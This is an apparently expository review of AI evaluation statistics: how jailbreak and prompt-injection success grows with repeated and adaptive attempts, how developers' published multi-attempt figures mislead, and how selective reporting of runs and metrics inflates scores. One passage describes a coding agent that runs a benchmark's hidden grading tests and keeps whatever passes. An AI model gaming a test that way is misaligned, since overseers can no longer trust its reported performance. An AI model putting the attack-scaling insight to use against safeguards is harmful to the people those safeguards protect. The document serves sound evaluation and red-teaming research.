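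A larger $\alpha$ makes the attacker's success grow faster. (One passage in the paper has this relation backwards.) The version that worked best starts from the success rate already measured at $n$ attempts and uses only $\alpha$ to extend it:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Feng and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$ in a simulation. With these values, a single attempt succeeds 9.1% of the time on average, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeds on 73.6% of requests, so 26.4% still fail. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies that failure rate by about $0.1^{0.4}$, or 0.398, which lowers it to 10.5% and raises the success rate to 89.5%. The exact Beta calculation gives a success rate of 89.4%.

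The obvious alternative is to put each request's observed rate $k_i/n$ directly into the formula for repeated attempts. This forecast is too low because it treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed. Feng and colleagues compared this method with SABER on HarmBench's 159 requests, with three attacks, two target models and two graders, predicting ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per request. The average error was 12.04 percentage points for the direct method and 1.66 for SABER. SABER's largest error came from random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. With 40 requests to learn from, its average error was still only 2.9 points.

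SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In three cases with a target of 95%, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The experiments also give a reason to distrust rankings of attacks based on one attempt. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes (strings added to the end of a request), but by the fifteenth attempt they did better.

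Two findings suggest that the Beta curve isn't quite right. SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in only two. When Schaeffer and colleagues fitted similar distributions to earlier data, they needed a third parameter, because the standard curve extends all the way to a success rate of 1, while even the easiest requests often had single-attempt success rates of only 1% or 10%. Starting from the measured ASR@n corrects for some of this mismatch, but Feng and colleagues tested the method only up to 1,000 attempts.

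### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent changes with the number of attempts, $N$. In this model, the logarithm of a request's success rate is approximately normally distributed. Near a success rate of zero, such a distribution falls off faster than any power, so extremely hard requests are rarer than a Beta curve implies. The local exponent, the slope of the failure curve at $N$ attempts on logarithmic axes, therefore keeps growing, roughly in proportion to $\log N$.

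In Biroli's measurements on small Qwen models, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. A rise alone is consistent with SABER, since under a Beta distribution the exponent also starts low and climbs. But it must level off at $\alpha$ once $N$ is much larger than $\beta$, and Biroli saw no sign of that.

Biroli fitted each curve to results from at most 100 altered versions of each of 400 harmful prompts, then tested it against a separate run of 10,000 versions per prompt. On two Qwen models, Biroli's forecast of the share of prompts for which no version had yet succeeded was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta forecast was off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and almost 2 on the larger. Across the graders, a plain power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20. A rising exponent would also explain why Hughes and colleagues'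 forecasts were too low for the weakest models and why SABER's were usually too low.

The practical difference is smaller than these factors suggest. On the smaller Qwen model, the Beta forecast was as accurate as Biroli's up to about 300 attempts, when fewer than one prompt in 1,000 still had no successful attempt, or less than half a prompt in a set of 400. The labels were also poor, since a blind human audit found that only 14% of the outputs the main grader had flagged on that model were harmful, against 79% for a stricter grader. Biroli repeated the comparison with the stricter grader's labels and with labels that required both graders to agree, and Biroli's model still forecast more accurately. All the targets were open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the attacks added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't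 do. A check with ordinary character changes gave the same structure.

### Whether the curve ever turns exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a different departure from the power law. When they added an optimised attack string to each request, failure on weaker models eventually fell exponentially:

$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

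One proposed explanation for the second factor is that a strong attack leaves even the safest request with some minimum chance of a lapse, $1 - e^{-\mu}$. Without the attack string, some requests have a chance arbitrarily close to zero, so $\mu$ is zero and the power law remains. The power law also remained for a stronger OpenAI model under attack.

Biroli points out that a limited test set can produce the same bend. If all but the hardest of a test's $P$ requests have succeeded, the average failure rate after $N$ attempts is a pure exponential, $(1 - p_{\min})^N/P$, where $p_{\min}$ is the hardest request's success rate. This explanation fits the Llama model that Schaeffer and colleagues treat as an exception, on which every request eventually succeeded. When Biroli calculated the curve for random subsets of the requests, the bend came after more attempts in larger subsets.

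That may not explain what Halder and colleagues saw. They used attack strings from methods such as GCG, which refines a string over many steps, and Biroli's model explicitly excludes such attacks. Biroli claims only that the crossover is "consistent with" a limited test set.

Running Halder and colleagues' attack on sets of, say, 400, 4,000 and 40,000 requests would distinguish between the two explanations. If the bend moves to higher numbers of attempts as the set grows, the limited set is the cause. If the bend doesn't move, the attack leaves every request with a minimum chance of success. The largest set could also test the power law, because hundreds of requests would still be unbroken after 10,000 attempts. The exponent would level off under a Beta distribution but keep climbing under Biroli's model. A third possibility is that the success rate levels off below 100%. *Systematic Scaling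 Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits four kinds of attack with a curve that rises and then flattens as the attacker uses more computing power.

When extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000, the choice of curve usually changes the estimate by a few percentage points, and SABER is good enough. None of the curves has enough evidence to support extrapolating from 100 attempts to 100,000.

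### New wording or another draw

An attacker with a fixed budget can spend it on new versions of a request or on further draws from the same version. Biroli separates the two, writing $N$ for the number of altered versions, or perturbations, and $M$ for the number of completions drawn from each. If $p$ is the success rate of one version of a request, then

$$\text{ASR@}(N,M) = \left\langle 1 - \left[\left\langle (1-p)^M \right\rangle_{\text{versions}}\right]^N \right\rangle_{\text{requests}}$$

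where the angle brackets denote averages. Take again the case in which 1% of a request's versions work 30% of the time and the rest never do. With 100 draws in total, 100 versions drawn once each succeed at least once with a probability of 26%. Ten versions drawn ten times each bring this down to 9%, and one version drawn 100 times to 1%. Draws from a useless version are wasted, so for a fixed number of draws, new versions are never worse on average.

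To predict the whole grid of $N$ and $M$, Biroli borrows a model of particles escaping from traps in a glassy material. A harmful output has to get over a barrier, and the chance of getting over it is

$$p = e^{-A - H/T}$$

(capped at 1), where $T$ is the temperature setting. $A$ is fixed for each request. $H$ is an extra height drawn at random for each perturbation, and its average also depends on the request. Five numbers describe how these two quantities vary across requests: the centre and spread of each, and the correlation between them. With those five numbers, the model matched measured success rates for up to 100 versions and 100 completions with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting every prompt separately, with 800 parameters, reduced the error only to 3.4 points.

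In this model, another completion helps an attacker as much as another version while $M$ is small, but it helps less as $M$ approaches $e^{\mu_A}$, where $\mu_A$ is the average of $A$. With Biroli's fitted values, that point is about 6 completions for the smaller Qwen model, 8 or 9 for the larger, 15 for Gemma-2-9B and fewer than 2 for Llama-3.1-8B. An attacker gains from repeating a version only if further completions take fewer resources than new versions, for instance because the server processes the prompt once and returns several answers.

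An evaluator who reports only "100 attempts" has therefore not fully described the test. One hundred versions with one draw each can give quite a different success rate from ten versions with ten draws each, even on the same model.

### What developers publish

Developers' multi-attempt figures come mostly from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported attack success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at 10 and 63.0% at 100 on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. If each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success against every target, independent attempts would succeed against 38% of targets after 10 and 99% after 100.

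The gap arises because some targets are easier to break than others. Suppose 63% of the targets broke on 7.5% of attempts and the other 37% never broke. That would give 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%, almost exactly the three figures. This is only one possible pattern, but a smooth Beta curve fits much worse, predicting about 85% at 100 attempts when matched to the first two figures. If a benchmark draws its attacks from a fixed pool, the pool may contain no working attack for some targets, and more attempts from it will never break them. An attacker who can write new attacks does not have this limit.

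The card for Opus 4.6 separates results by kind of agent. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. For an agent that uses a computer through its graphical interface, VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% at 200, or 57.1% at 200 with additional safeguards. The 78.6% and 57.1% figures correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later version of this test, so a single scenario changes the result by about seven percentage points.

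Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The attack success rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports tests with an automated attacker that had 200 attempts per scenario. The table compares the measured rates with the rates the average would imply if all targets were equally easy.

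| Model and test | Average success per attempt | Attempts | If all targets were equal | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | practically 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
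| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The last row is the most extreme. An average of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all from one of the 14 scenarios. About 7.5% of the attempts in that scenario succeeded, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13. Even so, 200 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5%.

The two ways of counting also gave opposite results in one of the coding tests. With probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions turned on, the share of successful attempts against Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios broken at least once rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Chance may explain this, but someone who saw only one of the figures would get the wrong idea of the other.

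In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the model its most robust yet on the newer Gray Swan benchmark, so attacks there should succeed less often against it than against Opus 5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, plots how often the model withstands every one of $n$ jailbreak attempts as $n$ grows, but gives a single average for OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection. The model resisted 99.79% of those attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A failure rate of 0.21% is compatible with very different risks from repeated attempts. If the failures all came from a few scenarios where the attack always worked, 100 attempts would break no more scenarios than one attempt. If every scenario had the same 0.21% failure rate, 100 attempts would break 19% of them.

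The order of models by average attack success rate can also change when attackers get repeated attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's average success rates for indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark with 15 attempts, Anthropic reports 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A customer choosing by the averages would have picked Luna as the safest, but it did worst on Gray Swan's benchmark. The attacks were different, so the number of attempts may not fully explain the reversal.

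### Fixed attacks and attackers who learn

Gray Swan's newer benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks that people wrote during a competition and that worked well across several models. Testing a new model on a fixed set like this is repeatable and takes few resources. But it measures resistance to attacks already found, usually against other models, and developers can train against similar ones. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security".

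Fixed attack sets can also bias comparisons between models. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak test from attacks that an automated attacker had designed against earlier GPT models, and says it therefore expects those models to score lower. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This tests whether the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but leaves the older models at a disadvantage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same disadvantage on Gray Swan's benchmark because it was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, so Anthropic says the results are not directly comparable.

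An adaptive attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt, so the success rate per attempt rises during the attack. Suppose it starts at 0.2% and each failure multiplies it by 1.1. The chance that the attacker has succeeded is then 6% after 15 attempts, compared with 3% at a constant rate, and 92% after 50 attempts, compared with 10%. Someone who measured only the first few attempts would hardly notice the difference. SABER and Biroli's model both assume that the attacker doesn't learn from earlier attempts, so neither can forecast this kind of attack.

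Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 suggest how large the gap can be. On the fixed benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time. When professional red-teamers (people hired to test a system by attacking it) targeted a web-browsing agent, 29.7% of attempts succeeded, and 71 of 129 scenarios had a successful attack within 10 attempts. The settings differ, and Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent was certain to see the attack, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole difference. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

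Even tests that developers call adaptive can fail to let the attacker adapt fully to the model being tested. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, the automated attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. In other respects the test favours the attacker, which has practised on the exact scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

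## Choosing which evaluation runs to publish

Most scores in system cards, papers and launch announcements come from tests the developer ran. If the developer ran a test several times and published one result, the score reflects which run it chose as well as the model. How much this choice can raise the score depends on how much scores vary between runs of the same model.

### How far apart the runs land

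In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine open models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the seed. AIME'24 has only 30 questions and AMC'23 only 40, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 or 2.5 percentage points. MATH500 has 500 questions. They reported a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on the two shorter tests.

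The upper end of that range can't be a standard deviation. If a model solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$, and its answers to different questions vary independently, its score on $n$ questions has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

because $p(1-p)$ is never more than a quarter. For 30 questions the limit is 9.1 points. The 15 points are probably the distance between a model's best and worst runs. Over 20 runs that distance is typically 3.7 standard deviations, which would make the standard deviation about 4 points. This is still enough to cause trouble. Several recent training methods reported improvements over a small DeepSeek model, and all of those improvements fall within the range that the DeepSeek model covers by itself when only the seed changes.

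Scores on longer tests vary less, but the variation is not negligible. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 set-ups ten times on 500 coding tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They warn that a rise from 31% to 33%, based on one run each, may be luck. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, one of two equally good agents will appear at least two points better than the other about 35% of the time.

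Besides the seed, an evaluator can vary the sampling settings and the computing cluster. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' experiments, changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. Running one model on five computing clusters moved its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. Each of these changes gives an evaluator more results to choose from and a reason to rerun the test that looks legitimate.

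### The gain from publishing the best of ten

For a coding agent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, publishing the best of ten runs adds about 2.3 points on average (1.54 standard deviations). For short tests, the limit on the standard deviation gives a ceiling on the gain:

| Questions in the test | Value of one question | Largest possible standard deviation | Largest gain from the best of ten runs |
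|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 points | 9.1 points | 14 points |
| 40 | 2.5 points | 7.9 points | 12 points |
| 500 | 0.2 points | 2.2 points | 3.4 points |

A gain of 14 points requires the model to have a 50% chance of solving each question, which won't happen on a real test. A more realistic model might always solve 5 of the 30 questions, never solve 15, and solve each of the other 10 in 40% of runs. Its true score is 30%, the standard deviation of a single run's score is 5.2 points, and the best of ten runs averages 38%.

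Publishing only a favoured model's best run distorts comparisons even when it raises the score only slightly. Suppose two models are equally good, and an evaluator runs the favoured one ten times and its rival once. Each of the 11 results is equally likely to be the highest, so the favoured model's best result beats the rival's ten times in eleven (ignoring ties). If the evaluator also runs the rival ten times and publishes its worst result, the expected gap on the coding test is 4.6 points.

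The tests that leave the most room for choosing a favorable run also take the fewest tokens to repeat. With Hochlehnert and colleagues' limit of 32,768 tokens per question, ten runs of AIME'24 use fewer than 10 million tokens. A single run of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents used an average of about 213 million.

Averaging many runs before publishing leaves much less to gain from picking the best result. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs for its AIME'24 figures, which cuts the standard deviation to an eighth of a single run's. For the model in the example, picking the best of ten such averages would take 640 runs and add only about one point. But Hochlehnert and colleagues list 21 open reasoning models whose published AIME'24 scores are based on anywhere from 1 to 64 runs, except for one whose number of runs isn't given.

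### The best seed in conventional machine learning

The practice of picking the best seed predates language models. In conventional machine learning, the seed usually governs training, so a new seed produces a slightly different model. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter*, measured the effect of this practice on 2,047 datasets where a program sorts table rows into two classes. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Reporting the best of ten seeds instead of the mean raised AUC by 0.045 on average and increased it on 92% of the datasets.

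A separate experiment varied the number of seeds. Random forests, which combine many decision trees grown on random samples of the data, gained 0.012 from the best of 5 seeds, 0.016 from the best of 10 and 0.026 from the best of 100. Logistic regression, which produces the same model whatever the seed, gained nothing. Dividing each of the forests' gains by the expected maximum for that number of seeds gives about 0.010, so the normal curve describes this selection well. At ten seeds, the gain of 0.016 is almost three times smaller than the 0.045 in the other experiment. The larger figure probably includes something besides the randomness of the forests, so the smaller one is the safer estimate.

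Roth concludes that the gain vanishes in datasets of about 5,000 rows. The average gain was 0.137 at 50 rows, 0.059 at 2,000 and 0.007 at 5,000. More data should leave less room for luck, but the last drop is too steep for that alone to explain. If the noise shrank with the square root of the number of rows, the gain at 5,000 would still be about 0.037. The figures up to 2,000 rows come from 239 datasets and the later ones from 152 larger datasets, so the change of datasets may account for part of the drop.

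Choosing among ten model configurations by their test scores gave a similar average gain of 0.040, but this gain persisted in larger datasets and was still 0.039 at 10,000 rows. Part of it is genuine, because Roth compared the chosen configuration with one picked at random, and some configurations are better than others. The same is true when a developer chooses among several versions of a language model.

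### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57% of their direct contests.

Developers can also test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under code names. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 10 private variants from Google, 7 from Amazon and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. The abstract of the NeurIPS version adds that the developer with 27 variants then released a model that took second place.

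A model's answer about who made it is weak evidence of its origin. Some of Arena's routing systems answered that Google or OpenAI had made them, and two of the 27 Meta identifications rest on a single answer. But Arena's operators, who know the true number, did not dispute this count in *Our Response*, though they disputed many of the paper's other claims.

The advantage gained from testing 27 variants is harder to estimate. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants averaging 1,200 points and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points above the average. (A summary box in the paper gives 100 points for 10 variants, which contradicts the text.) Arena correctly objected that the result depends entirely on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. For normally distributed scores, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the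 simulation cannot show whether real variants differ that much.

The researchers also submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the live site twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct. With intervals of about 21 points either way, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time. But the reply hardly answers the objection, since a developer can exploit this noise by submitting a model twice and keeping the higher score. A second test used two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is probably too large for noise alone, though one pair is little evidence of how widely variants usually differ.

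Separating noise from real differences, as Singh and colleagues do in an appendix, makes the dispute clearer. After 3,000 votes, noise gives a score a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The table shows the expected gain from keeping the highest-scoring variant, first if all variants are identical and then if their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the appendix's example. It uses the exact expected maximum instead of the paper's approximation, which is somewhat too high.

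| Variants tested | Gain if identical | Gain if they really differ | Part of the second gain that is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

Arena estimates that noise adds about 11 points after 50 tests, close to the 14 in the table. It also says, correctly, that this gain fades as new users vote on the released model, but the fading is slow if the old votes stay in the average. After 2,000 new votes on top of the original 3,000, three-fifths of the noise gain would remain. New votes don't reduce the part of the gain that comes from real differences between variants. If variants differ as much as in the example, a developer that tests 27 of them permanently keeps a lead of about 38 points.

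Arena considers that lead legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable for someone choosing among released models, since the released model does win those votes, but not for someone comparing developers. A developer whose variants average 32 points below a rival's can match the rival's score by testing ten variants while the rival tests one. The winning variant is also the one Arena's voters like most, and it may not be the best at anything else.

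Arena holds the scores of the private variants and could settle the size of the effect by publishing how widely they spread.

The defence fails if the variant on the leaderboard is not the model that users get, as happened with Llama 4. Meta had entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly downloadable version to the site. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, Arena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison was disappointed by this answer, which does not address the problem that a developer can decide what to release after seeing all the scores.

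In May 2025, LMArena, since renamed Arena, began marking a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel (LMArena, 2025). By spring 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) had extended the provisional label to every model that its developer had tested anonymously before release. A developer that previews a named model on the site before its general release must now confirm in writing that the previewed and released models are identical. The latest policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and still lets developers test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw any they don't like.

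Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score, including those of private variants. Arena adopted neither. Its changes address noise and swapped models, but a reader of the leaderboard still can't tell whether a model was the only variant its developer tested or the best of 27.

### Selecting with and without the answer key

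Selection doesn't always bias a score, and the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, shows when it does. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that experimental models had reached the gold-medal standard. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, each solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold. Google had worked with the organisers. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reports that OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs, and that they had to agree on every score.

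In the Scientific American article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl pointed out that AI models attempting Olympiad problems often write several solutions, grade them themselves and submit the strongest. She compared this to several students working separately and then meeting to choose one solution to hand in. Human scores would probably rise too if the rules allowed this.

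Terence Tao, another mathematician, argued more broadly that an AI tool's apparent ability can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources it gets and "how one reports their results". He illustrated this with the human contest. Each country sends six students, who work alone for four and a half hours on each of two days. Each team also has a leader, who takes no part in the exam.

The same students would get different scores under a different format. Suppose all six attempt every problem, and the leader reads their work and hands in the best solution to each. The team's score goes up, but it accurately measures six students and a leader working this way, because they could do the same on new problems next year and expect a similar result. Now suppose the leader waits for the jury's marks and then keeps the best-marked solution to each problem. That score is biased, because on a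 new problem there would be no marks to choose by.

The same test works for AI. Selection is part of the system if it could also run on a question whose answer nobody has yet, and the score is then a fair estimate of how the whole system performs. For example, a model might draft ten proofs and submit the one it judges soundest. Selection that needs the answer key, or a score computed from it, is outside the system and inflates the result, as when a researcher grades ten complete runs and publishes the best.

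Riehl's complaint is therefore about fairness, not bias. The gold-medal scores may describe the systems accurately and still be a poor comparison with a student who gets one attempt, or with a customer's single draw from the same model. If a model solves each of the five easier problems in 80% of draws, it solves all five only 33% of the time with one draw per problem. With four draws per problem and a perfect ability to recognise a correct proof, it solves all five 99% of the time. Epoch AI's *We Didn’t Learn Much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the year's results mainly showed progress in reliability, since five problems were of easy or medium difficulty and the sixth was extremely hard. Internal selection can produce that kind of progress.

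Other help can also be part of the system. The Gemini team gave its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions, according to the team's description quoted by Willison. This help doesn't bias the score as long as it didn't depend on the answers to the new problems, but anyone who wants to reproduce the result needs to know about it.

Selecting with the answer key biases the score, whether a person or a program does it. The team leader in the example does no harm by choosing without the marks, though the score then belongs to the students and the leader together. A coding agent can introduce the bias with no human involved. If it writes ten patches and submits one that passes the project's existing tests, the selection is part of the system being evaluated. If it runs the benchmark's hidden grading tests and keeps whatever passes, it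 is selecting with the answer key, and the score no longer predicts how the agent will do on a new bug.

OpenAI's model produced no solution to the sixth problem. Leaving it blank couldn't affect the total, because a blank answer and a worthless proof both earn zero points. On a test that reports the share of submitted answers that are correct, it would matter a great deal who decided to leave a question blank and whether they had seen the answer key.

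Companies could also have biased the published Olympiad results by choosing which entries to announce. Riehl writes that several companies quietly tested models on the problems. A company that keeps its participation secret until it has its marks can announce a good result and say nothing about a bad one. If it entered four models, each with an independent 30% chance of gold, it would have at least one gold medal to announce 76% of the time. According to *IMO 2025* (2025), an attendee's account, employees of one AI company approached the graders with laptops at a dinner after the closing ceremony and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. None of this proves that anyone hid a bad result. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether humans had helped.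 The Sizzle quotes his statement alongside Tao's warning about comparing AI models with the contestants without a controlled test.

### A selector tuned on the test

In practice, the line between selection by a system and selection by its developer blurs. Suppose a system draws ten answers to each question and uses a grading prompt, without access to the answer key, to pick one. That selection is part of the system. But if the developer wrote ten versions of the grading prompt, tried each on the same 30 questions, and published the score of the best version, then the developer used the answer key to choose the prompt that picked the answers.

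The published score is biased by an amount that depends on how many versions the developer tried, not on how many answers the system draws. If a run on the 30 questions has a standard deviation of 5 points and all ten prompts are equally good, the highest-scoring one will appear about 7.7 points better than it is. If some prompts really are better, part of the gain will persist in later runs.

Rerunning the winning version on the same questions removes some of the bias, because the new draws won't be as lucky as the ones that got it chosen. But the winning prompt may also happen to suit those 30 questions, and repeating the test won't correct for that. Correcting for both kinds of luck requires new questions.

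This worry is practical, because careful researchers recommend something similar. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise setting temperature and top-p to whatever works best for each model, so that unsuitable settings don't lower any model's score. They tried 11 temperatures. Suppose temperature made no difference and an evaluator averaged ten runs at each setting, with a standard deviation of 5 points per run. The best of the 11 averages would still be about 2.5 points too high. This tuning is fair if every model gets the same number of tries, since all the scores are then inflated by similar amounts. A developer that searches 11 settings for its own model and runs its rivals at their defaults gives itself an unfair advantage.

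### Evidence of deliberate selection

None of the arithmetic so far proves that anyone has selected runs dishonestly. With a standard deviation of 5 points, picking the best run would noticeably raise the reported score, and Meta had 27 private variants to choose from, which the rules allowed it to test. Singh and colleagues also noticed that Google took first place on the leaderboard twice within a week in November 2024, with different experimental versions of Gemini. They reasonably infer that Google was testing several versions at once. But that is normal in development, and we can't tell from the timing how Google decided which to release.

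Published scores that fall when someone else repeats the test are better evidence of selection. If developers published ordinary single runs, a repeat would score higher about as often as lower. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested recent models with 1.5 billion parameters under uniform conditions and found substantial drops from the published AIME'24 scores. Some of the difference may come from software and settings, which also varied between the original papers. Selection could account for the rest, even if nobody acted in bad faith. If twenty teams each run their new method once and only those with good scores write a paper, the published scores will be too high even though each paper reports its team's only run.

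The evidence closest to proof of deliberate selection is an admission by Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. He told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that Llama 4's results had been "fudged a little bit", and that the team had improved its scores by switching between models from one benchmark to another, according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. LeCun was leaving to launch his own start-up, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don’t tell a researcher like me what to do*, so he may have had reasons to be blunt about Meta. But his account fits what Arena had said about the customised Maverick nine months earlier.

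A developer can raise its reported average more by choosing a separate model for each benchmark than by choosing one model for all of them. Suppose it has ten equally good variants and ten benchmarks, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Publishing the variant with the best overall average raises that average by about 0.7 points. Picking the best variant separately for each benchmark raises it by 2.3 points, but no single model that anyone can use produced all of those scores.

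LeCun was describing a choice between different models, which can leave evidence. People could compare the Maverick on the leaderboard with the one Meta had released. If a developer instead runs one unchanged model ten times and deletes nine results, outsiders have no second model to compare. They can repeat the test and see the score fall by two or three points, but they would see the same drop if the developer had run it once and been lucky.

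## Pass@k and related metrics, and how each can be bent

A developer can publish every draw and still choose the score, because the score depends on how the draws are combined. Suppose the answer to a mathematics problem is 12, and a model's five draws give 15, 12, 15, 15 and 12. The model scores 40% if the developer averages over the draws. It passes if one correct draw is enough, but fails if every draw must be correct or if only the most common answer counts.

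Each of these statements corresponds to a common metric, which evaluators average over all the tasks in a test:

| Metric | The model succeeds on a task if | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | a single draw is correct | 40% |
| pass@k | at least one of k draws is correct | success at k = 5 |
| pass^k | all k draws are correct | failure at k = 5 |
| Majority vote | the most common of k answers is correct | failure at k = 5 |
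| Best-of-k with a selector | the draw that a selector picks is correct | depends on the selector |

For a given model and settings, pass^k is never higher than pass@1, and pass@1 is never higher than pass@k. Majority vote and best-of-k can't score higher than pass@k either, because they can only choose from the k sampled answers.

Pass@k became standard for code after *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test OpenAI's Codex. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same request right every time. A GPT-4o agent completed about 61% of its retail tasks in a single trial, but only about 25% in every one of eight trials.

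The names for majority voting are less settled. In *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), maj@k requires more than half of the answers to be correct, while cons@k requires only that the most common answer be correct. If two of five draws give the right answer and the other three give three different wrong ones, the model succeeds under cons@5 and fails under maj@5.

### Estimating the metrics from n draws

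An evaluator usually makes more draws than k and estimates the metric from all of them. Suppose $c$ of $n$ draws on a task succeed. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the draws, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the share with only successes is

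$$\widehat{\text{pass\^{}}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Both estimates are unbiased. Any $k$ of $n$ independent draws are also $k$ independent draws from the model, so a given group contains only failures with probability $(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the success rate per draw. The expected fraction of all-failure groups is therefore also $(1-p)^k$, even though the groups overlap. The same argument works for pass^k, using the probability $p^k$ that a group contains only successes.

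With three successes in ten draws, the estimates are:

- pass@1: 3/10, or 30%
- pass@5: 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%
- pass^2: 3/45, or 6.7%

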